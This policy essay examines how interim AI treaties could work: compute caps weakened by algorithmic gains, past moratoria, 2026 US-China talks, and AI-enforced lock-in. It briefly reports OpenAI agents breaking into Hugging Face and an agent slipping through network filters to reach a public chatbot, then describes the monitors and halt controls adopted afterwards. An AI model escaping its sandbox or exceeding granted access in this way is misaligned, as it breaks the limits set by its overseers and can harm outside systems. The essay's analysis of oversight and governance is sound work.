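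Algorithmic progress probably reduces the computing power needed for a given AI capability by more than the commonly assumed factor of three a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

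| Yearly efficiency gain | What a 10²⁷ cap permits after three years | Time for the effective limit to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 8 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 years |
| 3× (the common assumption) | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10³⁰ | 1 year |
| 50× (high end of the range) | 1.25 × 10³² | 7 months |

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study that found a gain of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and finds gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed to match an existing model halves every two months, though this depends on how the author weights each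 capability level. Researchers often don't know how much compute a company used, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to support a long trend.

The past rate of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to the rate under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain, whereas an earlier study estimated 22,000-fold. If that is right, some of the measured progress came from companies using more compute every year, and that part would stop if a cap stopped compute from growing. Epoch AI calculates that these results imply a gain of only 2.23 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that figure is a long extrapolation.

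Better training data can erode a cap on training compute. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. A company that already had a very large model when the cap took effect could use it to train strong models under the cap. Drafters could count the compute used to generate training data towards the limit, but this would not cover data that companies had already generated.

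A cap on training compute still slows progress as it erodes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued and efficiency also rose tenfold a year, a developer without a cap would have 125,000 times as much effective compute after three years, while a developer held to today's compute would have 1,000 times as much. Measured in orders of magnitude, the cap would prevent about two-fifths of the growth, or about three-fifths if efficiency rose only threefold a year.

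### Who may change the number

As algorithms improve, the legal limit on training compute has to keep falling to hold the effective limit constant. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, MacAskill's threshold would have to fall in three years from 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling MIRI proposes today. Each cut would outlaw training runs that companies had been doing legally the year before, so each would face opposition.

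If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it improves by about 21 percent in 30 days, so the Director-General's 30-day emergency power in MIRI's draft is better suited to a sudden discovery than to steady erosion. Both the US and China would have to accept a lasting cut to the limit. If either refused, the old limit would return and keep weakening as efficiency improved.

The drafters set a low ceiling partly to allow for better algorithms, but the margin is small. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling after one year. If it improved tenfold a year, that would take six months. Small unmonitored clusters would also become more useful. After a year of tenfold progress, sixteen H100s could do in about ten weeks what now takes them two years. Without MIRI's restrictions on research, the Council would have to agree to lower the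 limits repeatedly.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission can change this threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. MIRI's temporary changes, by contrast, lapse unless approved. But the Commission could also raise the threshold, and companies have a reason to ask for this as growing budgets push more of their models above it.

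Limits could also apply to the result of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that would use perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

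A developer could not get round a perplexity limit with a better algorithm, because the limit applies however the developer reaches it. But later training can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity. The parties would also have to agree on a test text and keep it out of the training data. A week after Stanciuc's report, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Relative capability is closer to what matters than perplexity is, but much harder to measure.

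### The record on AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company the same year. The call falls outside the four outcomes because no limit took effect. A lab that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors, and the letter provided no way to make them stop too.

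**The American reporting threshold.** In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, but did not ban such runs. The threshold was provisional and would apply until the Commerce Department set a better one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden issued it. He needed only a signature to do so because Congress had never passed the rule.

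Legislation is hard to undo, but lawmakers can postpone it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to move the date to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Of the four outcomes, this is closest to a temporary form of early repeal. If the new dates hold, the duties will only have started late.

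In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's change is an early repeal. OpenAI's requirements remain in its framework, but how strict they are now depends partly on its least careful competitor. Both companies were free to rewrite their own commitments.

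OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in.

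The next pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the condition for resuming was that OpenAI had confirmed the repair and done further security tests. The pause ended on 1 October.

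Both pauses ended more or less as planned and left stricter rules behind:

- After August, if OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring costs about a fifth of the computing power that it watches over.
- OpenAI barred its frontier training runs from the internet, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October.
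- A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

These rules may last, but even the internet ban is provisional. OpenAI intends to keep the ban until it is satisfied with its safeguards, according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian report on the resumption (2026). OpenAI chose when to stop, set the test for resuming and decided that it had passed. The two pauses are good evidence that a leading company will halt valuable work for a week or two after an alarming failure, but weak evidence about whether it would pause for several months, which would give rivals time to overtake it.

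The newest American limit took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import, so the new rule tightens the existing limits. It is too early to know whether it will last.

An "interim final rule" takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments on it, but this legal form is a poor guide to whether the rule will later be tightened or dropped. The American chip controls of October 2022 were issued as an interim final rule, and the Commerce Department tightened them a year later. A January 2025 rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world was also an interim final rule, but the next administration dropped it two days before companies had to start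 complying. Such controls may also be hard to enforce, since a customer can rent chips through a company registered elsewhere.

### Four older limits

AI limits are too recent to show what happens over decades, but four from other fields have known outcomes.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Its members were to review the decision by 1990 and consider other limits. In 1994 they accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, but they have never used it. Any new limit needs three-quarters of the votes, and Japan's 2018 proposal to resume commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27. Norway lodged an objection, which allows it to hunt whales legally, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume hunting. For the other members, the ban has lasted four decades.

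In October 2014 the US paused federal funding for certain gain-of-function studies, those that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had a policy for judging such research. Officials made exceptions for some projects, and lifted the pause in December 2017 when the new review process was ready. Of the four, this comes closest to a completed staged settlement, but the second stage was rather weak. The new process reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause.

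The nuclear test moratorium began in late 1958, when the US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. The American commitment was for one year. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the US free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. After that the moratorium depended on goodwill. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again, and did so on 1 September. The US resumed testing two weeks later. The three governments agreed on a partial ban in 1963, so the failure of the interim arrangement did not rule out a definitive one.

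New START, which limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, lost much of its force before it expired. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it by no more than five. They extended it by the full five in 2021, two days before it would have ended. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the US did too, but the two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

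| Limit | If nobody acts | Who gains from keeping it | Can others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling moratorium | The catch stays at zero | Most members, since few of them hunt whales | Mostly |
| Gain-of-function pause | Funding stays frozen | The public, if the research is dangerous, but not the laboratories | Yes for federal grants, rarely for other research |
| Nuclear test moratorium | After the first year, either side may test | Both sides, as long as neither expects to gain more by testing | Yes for large tests, no for preparations |
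| New START | The treaty ends | Both sides, through predictability | Missiles yes, warheads much less without inspections |

The default rule seems to matter most. The whaling ban survived because its opponents needed three-quarters of the votes to lift it, while New START ended even though both governments had some interest in keeping it. If the whaling commission had needed to renew the ban by a three-quarters vote every five years, Japan and its allies would probably have ended it long ago. Four cases can't prove this, and the whaling ban was also easier to keep because most of the countries voting for it gave up nothing.

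Who benefits from a temporary limit can change while it is in force, as happened before the Soviet Union decided to resume nuclear testing. Its preparations must have taken months, giving it a head start that the US could not see. As Finke warned, developers could also use an AI pause to prepare unseen, so inspectors would have to watch preparations as well as training.

Being able to detect breaches helps a limit survive only if the other parties can respond without abandoning it. Everyone could detect the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961, and the US responded by resuming its own. Norway's whaling is just as visible, but it has not led the other members of the International Whaling Commission to resume whaling, because most of them don't want to. AI developers are much more like the nuclear powers, because if one openly broke a pause, its rivals would want to follow at once.

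If an AI treaty copied the whaling commission's default, its compute cap would not expire, but it could still erode. A catch limit of zero means the same thing however good the ships become, while a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP allows more capable AI every year as algorithms improve. To prevent this, the drafters would need a default under which the cap fell each year, perhaps tenfold, unless those who wanted a looser limit won a vote to stop the cut.

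The schedule could easily be wrong. If efficiency doubled each year, a cap that fell tenfold a year would be 125 times too strict after three years. If efficiency rose fiftyfold each year, the cap would be 125 times too loose by then. The parties would therefore have to measure algorithmic progress regularly and correct the schedule, which would require access to training records that companies now keep secret.

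## Is there time for two stages?

The parties to an AI treaty could correct their compute cap accurately every year and still run out of time to negotiate the second stage. Earlier staged settlements were slow:

| Settlement | Time to agree on the first stage | Time from first stage to second | Technical change in that time at ten times the usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 3 years 9 months | 2 years 7 months | 26 years' worth |
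| Intelsat | 2 years | 8 years 6 months | 85 years' worth |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 3 years | 25 years | 250 years' worth |

Some of these delays were deliberate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members chose a 25-year term, and Intelsat's committee had more than four years before its report was due. An AI treaty could schedule its second stage much sooner. But interim deals are not always quick. South Africa's parties took longer to agree on their interim constitution than on the final one.

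### A century of progress in a decade

The tenfold pace in the table comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue in their Forethought paper that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's capacity for research grows much faster. By their figures, efficiency gains let developers run about ten times as many copies of a model on the same chips each year, and the computing power available for running models rises about 2.5-fold. Together these would increase the number of AI systems doing research 25-fold a year.

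This makes little difference while AI does a small share of research. But once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, total research effort would rise about 13-fold in the following year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the growth in computing power to reach limits, such as electricity supply, within a decade. Even so, they estimate that AI research effort could grow a hundred-billion-fold over the decade, or just over tenfold a year. They also think there is a roughly even chance of a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. In that case, they estimate that research effort would grow about 40-fold a year.

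By a rough calculation, the argument would hold even if AI research effort grew much more slowly than 25-fold a year. Suppose technology depends only on the total amount of research ever done, and human research would otherwise keep growing by 5 percent a year. People would then do about 2,700 times as much research over the next century as they now do in a year. If AI research effort started level with human effort and grew 25-fold a year, it would produce that much in under three years. If it grew just over twofold a year, it would take ten years.

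The estimate therefore depends only weakly on the growth rate, and much more on whether extra thinking produces new technology. Research also needs experiments, and if a tenth of a project's time goes on steps that nobody can shorten, it can never go more than ten times as fast. AI can run more experiments at once or choose better ones, but a drug trial still has to wait for patients to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

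They also assume that current trends will continue past the point where AI matches human researchers, and that a thousand extra copies of a model contribute as much as a thousand extra people. They acknowledge that the second assumption is debatable.

A staged settlement could fail even if average progress across fields is slower than forecast, because the fastest-moving fields could upset the balance between the parties first. If hacking or weapons design made decades' worth of progress in a year, slower progress in medicine would hardly matter to the negotiators.

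Human institutions would not speed up to match the technology. If technology moved ten times as fast and people did not, the effect would be like everyone being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test would then have come in early 1927. A negotiation as long as South Africa's second stage would therefore have begun before anyone had discovered nuclear fission and ended after nuclear weapons existed.

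### Current evidence on speed

Falling prices give some support to the claim that AI is quickly becoming more efficient. According to Forethought, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in less than three years. Prices also depend on chips and profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to efficiency.

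On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he bases this on conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies. The warning is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it relies partly on people who sell AI.

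Some forecasts of AI progress have been far too cautious, and others much too bold. In 2021, a group of forecasters predicted that AI would not solve half the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, until about 2025. A model did so in 2022. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year, but there were none in 2020.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen. Governments have not begun the first stage. If AI systems could take control within three years, governments would have barely more time for both stages than South Africa took for its second.

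New technology usually takes longer to spread through the economy than to invent. Factories took decades to replace steam engines with electric motors. AI may spread faster, since people can use it on devices they already own. Official procedures can also cause delays, even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators did not hold a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine until almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

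Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with unemployment, and perhaps with some military uses, since armies also need factories and training. But it does little to reduce the risk of a decisive strategic advantage, which a company or government could gain from AI in its own data centres before most businesses had adopted the technology.

### What governments agreed in 2026

Diplomacy between the US and China moved quickly in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the proposal to Chinese officials on 20 September, and that the talks did not cover chip export controls. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), the Chinese commerce ministry counted an exchange in that round of trade talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

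Late on 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's official American name promises more than its agenda.)

The two governments had agreed in less than a week, but on very little. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel. Nearly eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

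On 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The newspaper added that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he referred to "any military decisions", but at others only to major military actions or operations. The narrower wording would allow AI to act alone in smaller ones.

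The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention an agreement on military AI. Neither this account nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. If the November exchange produced any of these, neither government emphasized it.

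Britain has proposed something broader. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its four guardrails are:

- human control of AI, including the ability to notice when it is going wrong and step in
- openness about risks and quick reporting of incidents
- checks on developers by independent experts
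- use of AI for public benefit, and keeping it away from bad actors

None of these is the first stage of a settlement. The incident channel does not limit what anyone may build. The Shenzhen understanding is closest to an interim rule, but neither leader has published a text, a way to check compliance or a date for replacing it. The Manchester Compact is still a proposal, and its guardrails are aims rather than rules.

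Crisis channels may still be useful preparation. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. A channel that worked during one serious incident would also give each side some evidence that the other tells the truth even when it is embarrassing. That evidence is worth having before either has to rely on the other's reports about training runs.

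### Does speed rule out staging or require it?

Rapid AI progress could defeat a staged settlement in two ways. One country or company might win before governments agreed on the interim rules, or the leader might pull so far ahead during the first stage that the second became a formality. On this view, anything that matters has to go into the first agreement, and the promise of a second mainly persuades weaker countries to accept bad terms.

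The opposite view is that a fast transition is the best reason for an interim deal. Governments that have only a year cannot write a good constitution for a world with superintelligence, but they might agree to stop certain training runs, protect each other from attack and meet again. Intelsat's founders signed within two years because they left so many decisions for later.

The answer depends largely on whether the first stage slows AI down. Under MIRI's halt, AI might progress only modestly during a nine-year negotiation, provided the parties kept lowering the compute thresholds. If the interim rules instead let development continue at full speed, the same nine years could bring ninety years of technical change at the ordinary pace. MacAskill's joint project is closer to the second case. Its members would have up to five years after AGI to replace the interim rules, and at the pace he and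 Moorhouse expect, half a century of progress could happen in that time.

The treaty could require the project to use its lead to pause during the second-stage negotiations, and could freeze members' existing rights until those negotiations finish. Without a pause, the sceptics are probably right that a fast intelligence explosion would leave too little time for two stages. A channel for reporting incidents would not change that, because it gives governments information but no extra time.

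### Would a one-month convention help only at medium speed?

MacAskill's one-month convention faces a similar objection, that it would be useful only if AI takes off at an intermediate speed. If AI takes off very quickly, the delegates will arrive too late, and if it takes off slowly, governments can negotiate in the ordinary way.

Suppose the expert panel needs six weeks to recognise an intelligence explosion, and governments need another two weeks to make their developers pause. If the leading country needs only two months to gain a decisive advantage, the pause begins just as other countries lose their bargaining power. If it needs a year, the pause begins with ten months to spare. If it needs ten years, governments could hold several conventions and would not have to rely on this one.

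The objection is mostly right, but a pause halts AI development for everyone who observes it. The explosion therefore only has to be slow enough for the panel to act and the shutdown to take effect, even if the negotiations take longer. Governments could make the convention useful in faster cases by choosing an earlier trigger, though this would cause more false alarms. The trigger should probably rely on measures of AI research rather than macroeconomic indicators, because if adoption is slow, an intelligence explosion might not show up in economic statistics until very late.

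A slow takeoff would make the convention less necessary, though a fixed meeting might still force governments to decide things they would otherwise put off.

The bigger difficulty is getting the treaties approved after the month ends. Governments took 16 months to approve Intelsat's definitive agreement after it opened for signature. At ten times the usual pace, about 13 years' worth of change would happen in that time. If development resumed while legislatures debated the new treaties, the delegates might fail despite having met in time. To avoid this, they would have to extend the pause until the treaties took effect, or agree to apply the main rules provisionally from the day they signed.

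### Which steps AI can shorten

AI may be able to help with the negotiations themselves. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, assigned people in a dispute to an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. It also seemed to help people find deals that were better for both sides, but that effect was only marginally significant. Experienced diplomats would be harder to outperform than novices, and the participants did not have to persuade a parliament to accept their deals.

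AI could more clearly save time in preparing for talks. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that can talk privately with every negotiator at once, then write a report for the human mediator. In a treaty with 50 parties, this could replace weeks of separate meetings. But governments may not reveal their real minimum terms to a system built by a rival's company. An AI adviser that flattered its users could also slow talks by assuring each government that its demands were reasonable.

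| Step | What takes the time | How much AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing options | Research and consultation | A great deal |
| Drafting | Wording, translation, checking for contradictions | A great deal |
| Finding a compromise | Hidden priorities and bad feeling | Somewhat |
| Winning consent at home | Debates, votes and sometimes elections | A little |
| Building trust | Seeing the other side keep its promises | Mainly with inspections |

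Intelsat's history suggests how much time AI drafting might save. Its definitive arrangements took effect four years after the first conference on them opened. A working group spent about nine months of that time turning a compromise into a draft. If AI had done all the drafting overnight, the process would still have taken more than three years. AI might also have found the compromise sooner, but the parties would still have had to accept it.

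South Africa's parties had two years to write an education clause, and still needed a deadline to make them give way.

Governments could do some of the slow work in advance. Legislatures could approve interim rules now, to take effect only when an agreed trigger was met. Meanwhile, AI systems could help prepare drafts for the second stage. Because the legislatures would be consenting to rules for circumstances they had not yet seen, they would probably accept only a short list with an early review date.

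## Would enforcement by AI make the first stage permanent?

Legislatures that approve interim rules with an early review date expect to be able to change those rules when the date comes. They have usually been right, because no government has found a reliable way to prevent change, but AI systems that enforced the rules might make it possible to do so.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed case that this is possible. They argue that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

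### Why regimes have ended

| Cause of past instability | Example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and spare copies survive accidents and assassinations |
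| Technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant power with enough loyal AI could stay ahead of any group that a new invention helped |
| Internal revolt | An army launches a coup, or lets one happen | AI systems replace the soldiers and officials whose support the regime needs |

These causes matter to different degrees for an interim arrangement. Few leaders would die of old age in five or ten years. Even over longer periods, aging may have only a modest effect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged.

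Internal revolt matters much more. A governing board that ignored its deadline for ending the first stage would normally need soldiers, police and engineers to cooperate, and enough refusals would end its rule. If obedient AI did those jobs, the board could stay in power without their cooperation.

AGI alone would not remove foreign pressure. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one. MacAskill's nine-member project would not include China, so outsiders could put pressure on the board until the project gained a decisive strategic advantage.

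### How an institution could preserve its goals

The founders would first have to record what they wanted in enough detail to cover situations they had not foreseen. Written documents do this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. An AI that had learned the founders' aims thoroughly could answer such questions, and the institution could store that AI as a file.

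Error correction would keep the file intact. The simplest method is to store several copies and use whatever value most of them have for each bit. If each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of damage, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. With eleven copies, the chance falls to about one in two billion. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

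The institution would then need AI systems that faithfully carried out the recorded goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than the general alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban competing systems, which would let it use AI that was slow and expensive to check. Small misreadings of the goal might not matter much.

Value drift is harder to rule out, because an AI's values may change as it learns on the job. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and have them compare conclusions. It could frequently reset the systems that do routine work, and have less experienced copies supervise those that have learned a lot. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical and technological research that might unsettle its AI's values.

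Finally, the institution would have to prevent disruption from outside. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power, and ask whether it could afford to have an AI watch every person. In 2022, about $10 an hour would rent computing power that probably at least matched a human brain's. At that price, watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past, and another decade of such declines would bring that down to between about $300 and $15,000.

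They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building a rival power or weapons of mass destruction, and from leaving to settle parts of space it did not control.

### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues use "AGI" to mean AI that can do all tasks, including physical work, at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They don't claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, since developers might need more time to make it reliable enough.

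They consider the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that AI would stay faithful, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating. It also seems more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation.

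Finnveden and colleagues describe what people could do but say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They also don't argue that stability is always bad. An institution might resist every source of change except the ones its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

An interim arrangement could fail by lasting only decades too long. If a board that should have handed over power after five years kept it for fifty, most of the people who had agreed to the bargain would die before the second stage began. Doubts that AI could enforce an arrangement for thousands of years without drift are therefore only a little reassuring.

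### How a short term could become a long one

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then put the AGI in charge of the military and police, or of the AI systems that ran them. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

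The rulers would not need all of this at the start. Suppose a world government can very probably hold power for 10 years, and uses that time to secure its power for the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer terms alone would not make the government permanent, however. Seventeen terms that doubled in this way would add up to about 1.3 million years, but if each carried a 10 percent risk of failure, the government would have only a 17 percent chance of surviving them all. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved with each term, the government would have an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. The rulers would have to become steadily better at holding power, and improving AI might allow them to do so.

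Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to expect the first stage to become permanent. They argue that AGI could make wars and shifts of power happen so fast that leaders would have to invest in stability just to keep power for their own lifetimes. Much of that work, such as setting up central enforcement of international agreements and developing methods for vetting important AI systems, only has to be done once. Leaders who had done it might then extend their rule with little extra effort. An interim arrangement for AI would need much of the same enforcement and vetting for legitimate reasons.

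The danger is greater for MacAskill's project than for MIRI's halt. The project would build the AI needed for permanent enforcement, while MIRI's ceiling on training is meant to prevent anyone from building it. A treaty can become permanent without AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, but that treaty's members can still withdraw or refuse to carry it out.

### Who could block the second stage

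Suppose that MacAskill's project develops AGI in 2031, so the members have until 2036 to agree on definitive arrangements, but by 2035 the US would rather keep the interim rules. Its options depend on whom or what the AI enforcers obey.

If the enforcers must **obey the current board**, the board can postpone or ignore the deadline, and the enforcers will go along with it. If the US controls enough votes, it can block the second stage on its own. The board can quickly correct most mistakes in the enforcers' instructions, but if the mistake was to trust the board, nobody else can correct it. The enforcers would also have to decide whom to obey if two groups each claimed to be the lawful board.

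Authority could transfer on a fixed date. The enforcers would obey the interim board until that date and its successor afterwards, so the US would gain nothing by stalling. If the members had not agreed on a successor by then, the enforcers would need a default, such as a board on which no country has more than 40 percent of the votes. Members that liked the default might then stall instead.

A badly chosen date would also be dangerous, because the transfer might fall in the middle of a war or before anyone had checked that the successor was competent. South Africa's parties relaxed their deadline a few weeks before it fell due, and enforcers of this kind would have ignored the amendment.

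AI enforcers could protect only the amendment procedure, accepting any change made through it and stopping all others, including a coup. They would not enforce the 2036 deadline, so the interim board would stay in office if no replacement won enough votes. Under MacAskill's draft, the US could veto any amendment, and the enforcers would be protecting that veto. Members could correct mistakes in the ordinary rules but not in the amendment procedure.

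| Enforcers' instruction | Who can block the second stage | If the instruction proves mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the current board | The board, or whoever controls its votes | The board can change it, and nobody else can |
| Transfer authority on a fixed date | Nobody, unless the successor is missing or someone has captured it | The transfer goes ahead anyway |
| Protect only the amendment procedure | Any group large enough to defeat an amendment | Members cannot repair the procedure |

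The drafters could combine a fixed date with a limited option to postpone it. For example, the enforcers might transfer authority in 2036 unless members with four-fifths of the votes approved a one-year delay. Members could approve at most two delays, so the latest possible date would be 2038. The US could hold at most 77.6 percent of the votes, so it could not approve a delay alone.

### A sunset clause that enforces itself

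Reliable AI enforcers could also make a sunset clause credible for the first time. In 1964 the US promised only to negotiate over Intelsat, and the Europeans had no way of forcing it to do more. With reliable enforcers, a government could make a promise that it could not later break, even if it regretted making it.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. MacAskill suggests something similar for treaties between two countries. Each country would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI was aligned with the treaty. He thinks both sides might want such treaties to avoid the losses of conflict, and says the treaties need not last forever.

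Enforcement by AI could make the first stage easier to agree on. Suppose a weaker country values unequal interim terms at 3 points a year, shared control at 6, and staying outside at 4. If only the years after the deadline count, it should join if it thinks the chance of a handover to shared control is above one in three. A much stronger country's promise alone might not meet that test, but one backed by reliable enforcers would.

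The leading country would have to accept the enforcers before it was strong enough to refuse them. It could also cheat by keeping an army of people or undeclared AI outside the system. Enforcers strong enough to overrule the strongest member would be very dangerous if they went wrong.

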